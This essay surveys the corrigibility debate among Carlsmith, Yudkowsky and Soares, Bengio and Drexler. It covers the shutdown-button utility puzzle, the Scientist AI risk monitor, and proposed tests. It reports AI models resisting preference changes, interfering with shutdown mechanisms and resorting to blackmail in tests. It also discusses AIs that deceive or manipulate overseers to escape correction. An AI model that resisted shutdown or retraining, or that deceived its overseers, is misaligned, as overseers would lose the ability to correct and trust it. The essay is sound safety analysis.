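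He thinks corrigibility leaves more room for error because it depends on a different kind of motive. Someone might refuse to lie even when telling the truth now will lead them to tell five lies later. They rule out any action that is a lie, rather than trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. A corrigible AI could treat resisting shutdown in the same way. The rule only has to sort actions correctly, which is like recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph. A sovereign AI looks for the outcome that best fits its values, which is more like searching for the most cat-like image possible, where a small flaw in the concept can ruin the result.

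Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI committed to "schmonesty", a concept that differs slightly from honesty but has matched it in every test. The two will give different answers in some cases, but two honest people also disagree about unusual cases, and we don't conclude that one of them will betray us. An AI could even fail to follow its instructions in an unfamiliar situation without doing great harm, if it became useless or odd instead of seeking power. In Carlsmith's view, pessimists have argued that slightly wrong values are disastrous in a sovereign AI, but haven't made a comparable argument about slightly wrong rules in a corrigible one.

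This is a good reply to the claim that an AI's motives must be exactly right, but it doesn't show that corrigibility is easy. Carlsmith describes two main difficulties. Suppose someone tells an AI to make as much money as it can over ten years without lying. First, the AI might find a plan that deceives people without technically lying, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Second, the rule against lying needs the right weight. The AI will break the rule when enough money is at stake if the weight is too low, and may be so cautious about saying anything false that it gets nothing done if the weight is too high.

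Another reader doubted that training would make such rules part of what an AI wants. People often follow norms because they care how they look to themselves and others, much as Byrnes describes. Developers mostly reward AIs for results, so the rules might stay separate from the AI's goals, and the AI might plan around them. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that any other goal, including "make the world good", gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown.

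### The shutdown button

Soares discussed these issues with Carlsmith before the essay came out, but doesn't seem to have published a full reply. The book's online material had already given reasons to think corrigibility is hard. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (September 2025) reprints the main passages, which describe a puzzle that MIRI researchers worked on for years.

Suppose an AI has a score, U1, for carrying out instructions. When someone presses a button, it should switch to another score, U2, for shutting down cleanly. An AI that maximizes U1 will try to keep people away from the button, because shutting down would lower its expected U1. So the designers have the AI maximize a combined score, V, which equals U1 if nobody has pressed the button and U2 if somebody has.

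If the AI expects 10 points from carrying on and 6 from shutting down, it still has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. The designers can rescale the scores so that it expects 10 either way. But if its work then goes badly and it expects only 4 points from carrying on, it can gain 6 points by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. MIRI held workshops with mathematicians, and nobody found a good solution.

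Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that corrigibility is "anti-natural" because an AI solves hard problems by finding ways around obstacles, and its overseers can be obstacles. Carlsmith replies that their argument assumes an AI that always maximizes one consistent score. Some theorists think capable AIs will have to be like this, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a series of trades that otherwise leaves it where it started. But an AI that refuses to lie can have consistent preferences at any one moment, and avoiding such trades may matter little in practice. One reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* pointed out that people and companies don't maximize a single score either.

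The puzzle therefore shows that one natural design fails, and perhaps that the problem is harder than it looks, but it doesn't show that every design must fail. Experiments haven't settled the matter. The book's online material cites tests in which Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, resisted changes to its preferences, as Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted. A critic replied that later research found similarly capable models that didn't resist. The critic also cited tests by Palisade Research in which models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, and an investigation by Neel Nanda that attributed this to confusing instructions. A Palisade employee answered that some models had interfered even after clear instructions, and that moving the instructions to a place with more authority made the interference worse.

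### The test nobody can run in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers can't test an AI under the conditions that matter most. They compare this to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, could be trusted to run the country by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behavior proves little. Similarly, an AI that can't defeat its overseers is in a very different position from one that can. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, they add that almost every choice a superintelligence makes would be extreme by today's standards, because it would have options that no person or AI has had.

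Carlsmith agrees that there may be a first occasion on which an AI could succeed in taking over, but thinks developers can reduce how much changes at that point. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no real chance to seize power, test it thoroughly at its new level of ability, and only then give it more freedom. In a December 2025 talk, he compared this to getting to know someone well before giving them a high-stakes job, which is much less risky than giving them the job and a mind-altering drug on the same day.

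This would help only if developers were willing to go slowly and the AI wasn't deceiving them. An AI that behaves well to gain freedom later would make the tests misleading. Carlsmith says he is very worried about this and thinks strange motives are one way it could arise. During the talk, an audience member also argued that an AI that searches through a huge number of plans is more likely to find one that its rules wrongly allow, just as someone who searches for pictures that fool an image network will find them. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry, though he thinks rules that reject actions may be less vulnerable to it than goals are.

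He also concedes that strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and that an AI that could destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard than an image network. He finds it plausible that current AIs are quite alien underneath, and cites the odd fragments from o3's reasoning traces as a hint of this. Relying on strange drives to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power "seems extremely dangerous" to him, and he hopes that safer, less capable AIs will help researchers find another way to build superintelligence. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that strange motives are frightening, but doesn't think they make disaster nearly certain.

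### Where the concepts have to be ours

Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that similarity to humans matters much more when people must think hard about what a concept means to tell whether an AI has applied it correctly. People extend their concepts to new cases by going back and forth between general principles and their judgments about examples. Someone deciding whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments may change their principles or their judgments about particular cases. There might not be one correct result that any intelligent being would reach, but we may still care that an AI reaches the result we would accept after careful thought.

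Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A superintelligence might be able to predict how each way of presenting a question would change a person's answer. Brainwashing is clearly wrong, but it is less clear when emotional language or a choice of emphasis becomes manipulation. The AI can't always ask people, because the way it asks may determine their answer. If it extended the concept of manipulation in a way we would reject, it could control people while sincerely following a rule against manipulating them.

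To avoid this, an AI has to be capable of the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection and disposed to use it in its own decisions. A con artist, for example, may know exactly what most people would count as manipulation but not care. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to have the capability eventually, so he worries more about the disposition. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* also gives reasons for optimism about the capability, including that philosophy needs no laboratory and that AI could copy whatever allows people to make progress in it.

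Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, was less confident and worried that AIs might surpass people in most fields while still lagging in philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to stop. Human judges are slow, disagree with one another, and may not be reliable when an AI is very good at persuading them. It also isn't clear whose philosophy an AI should learn. Carlsmith acknowledges this last problem but doesn't try to solve it.

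He plans to deal with obvious dangers first, since an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that it shouldn't kill people or copy itself onto another company's computers. Safe AIs could then help with the harder questions. But he admits that manipulation may have to be dealt with early too, because researchers would be relying on advice from AIs that could manipulate them. This weakens his case that corrigible AIs can be quite alien. An AI might respect the shutdown button and still talk its overseers out of pressing it, so its concept of manipulation may have to be close to ours from the start.

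### Safety through being unlike us

Human-like motives could also make an AI less corrigible. People resist being killed or brainwashed, and we don't usually blame them for it. In his December 2025 talk, Carlsmith suggested that if AIs turn out to have human-like characters, their situation could be a problem, since few people would accept the tests, retraining and constant monitoring that an AI goes through. He also suggested a middle course: an AI could refuse to take part in something wrong without trying to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down.

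Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather not build AI with a human-like will. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data. Another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. Unlike a language model, which learns to imitate what people write, this system would try to explain why they wrote it, so it could analyze people's lies without learning to imitate them.

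Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI to check the actions of other AIs. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and the Scientist AI has two theories about what will happen. Under the first theory, which has a 95% probability, the risk of serious harm is 0.1%. Under the second, which has a 5% probability, the risk is 40%. The combined risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.1%. If the limit is 1%, the system blocks the action. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the action.

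The Scientist AI design avoids many questions about motives, but to estimate the risk of harm, the system would still have to share our concept of harm, or at least be able to predict how we would apply it. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Even without this, predictions can change what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build the system. The 2025 paper was a research plan, and no full-scale Scientist AI seems to exist yet.

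Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even very advanced AI could consist of many separate services, such as designing a product or checking a proof, with no overall agent that has its own goals. He thinks much of this debate starts from a mistaken picture of minds. Until recently, every intelligent thing we knew was an animal, and animals that didn't protect themselves left few descendants, so we expect any intelligent system to be a single, lasting agent with its own goals and a will to survive. But developers select AI systems for how well they do tasks.

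This usefully corrects the idea that intelligence by itself brings a will to survive. It applies less well to systems that learned from human writing, which is full of characters who want to survive, and the tests in which Claude turned to blackmail suggest that models can pick this up. Companies also want agents that work for long periods, and Carlsmith expects people to want some AIs that pursue results years away. He sees little commercial reason to build AIs that care about the distant future, which is very different. But the demand for long-running agents makes a world of narrow services seem less likely unless developers choose it.

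### What would prove each view wrong?

These views make different predictions, though some are easier to test than others.

| View | What it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Good behavior breaks down once an AI can escape correction | Highly capable AIs keep accepting correction when they believe they could avoid it |
| Carlsmith | AIs with somewhat strange motives can still reject dangerous options in new situations | Small differences in concepts often lead to power-seeking, even after careful testing |
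| Bengio and colleagues | An AI can become very good at prediction without acquiring goals | A system trained only to predict starts shading its answers to influence people |
| Drexler | A drive to survive comes from how people build and train AI, not from intelligence itself | Systems trained on narrow tasks, without human text, start protecting themselves as they improve |

The prediction that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares is the hardest to test, because a proper test would give an AI a real chance to take over. A simulated chance is safer, but the AI may realize it is being tested. Carlsmith's prediction is easier to study, at least in part. Researchers could train several models on slightly different concepts of honesty, check that they behave alike on ordinary tasks, then give them harder tasks and more ways to get around their instructions. If the models differed only in how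 they handled white lies, that would support Carlsmith. If some of them began to deceive their overseers to gain more control, that would suggest corrigibility is fragile too.
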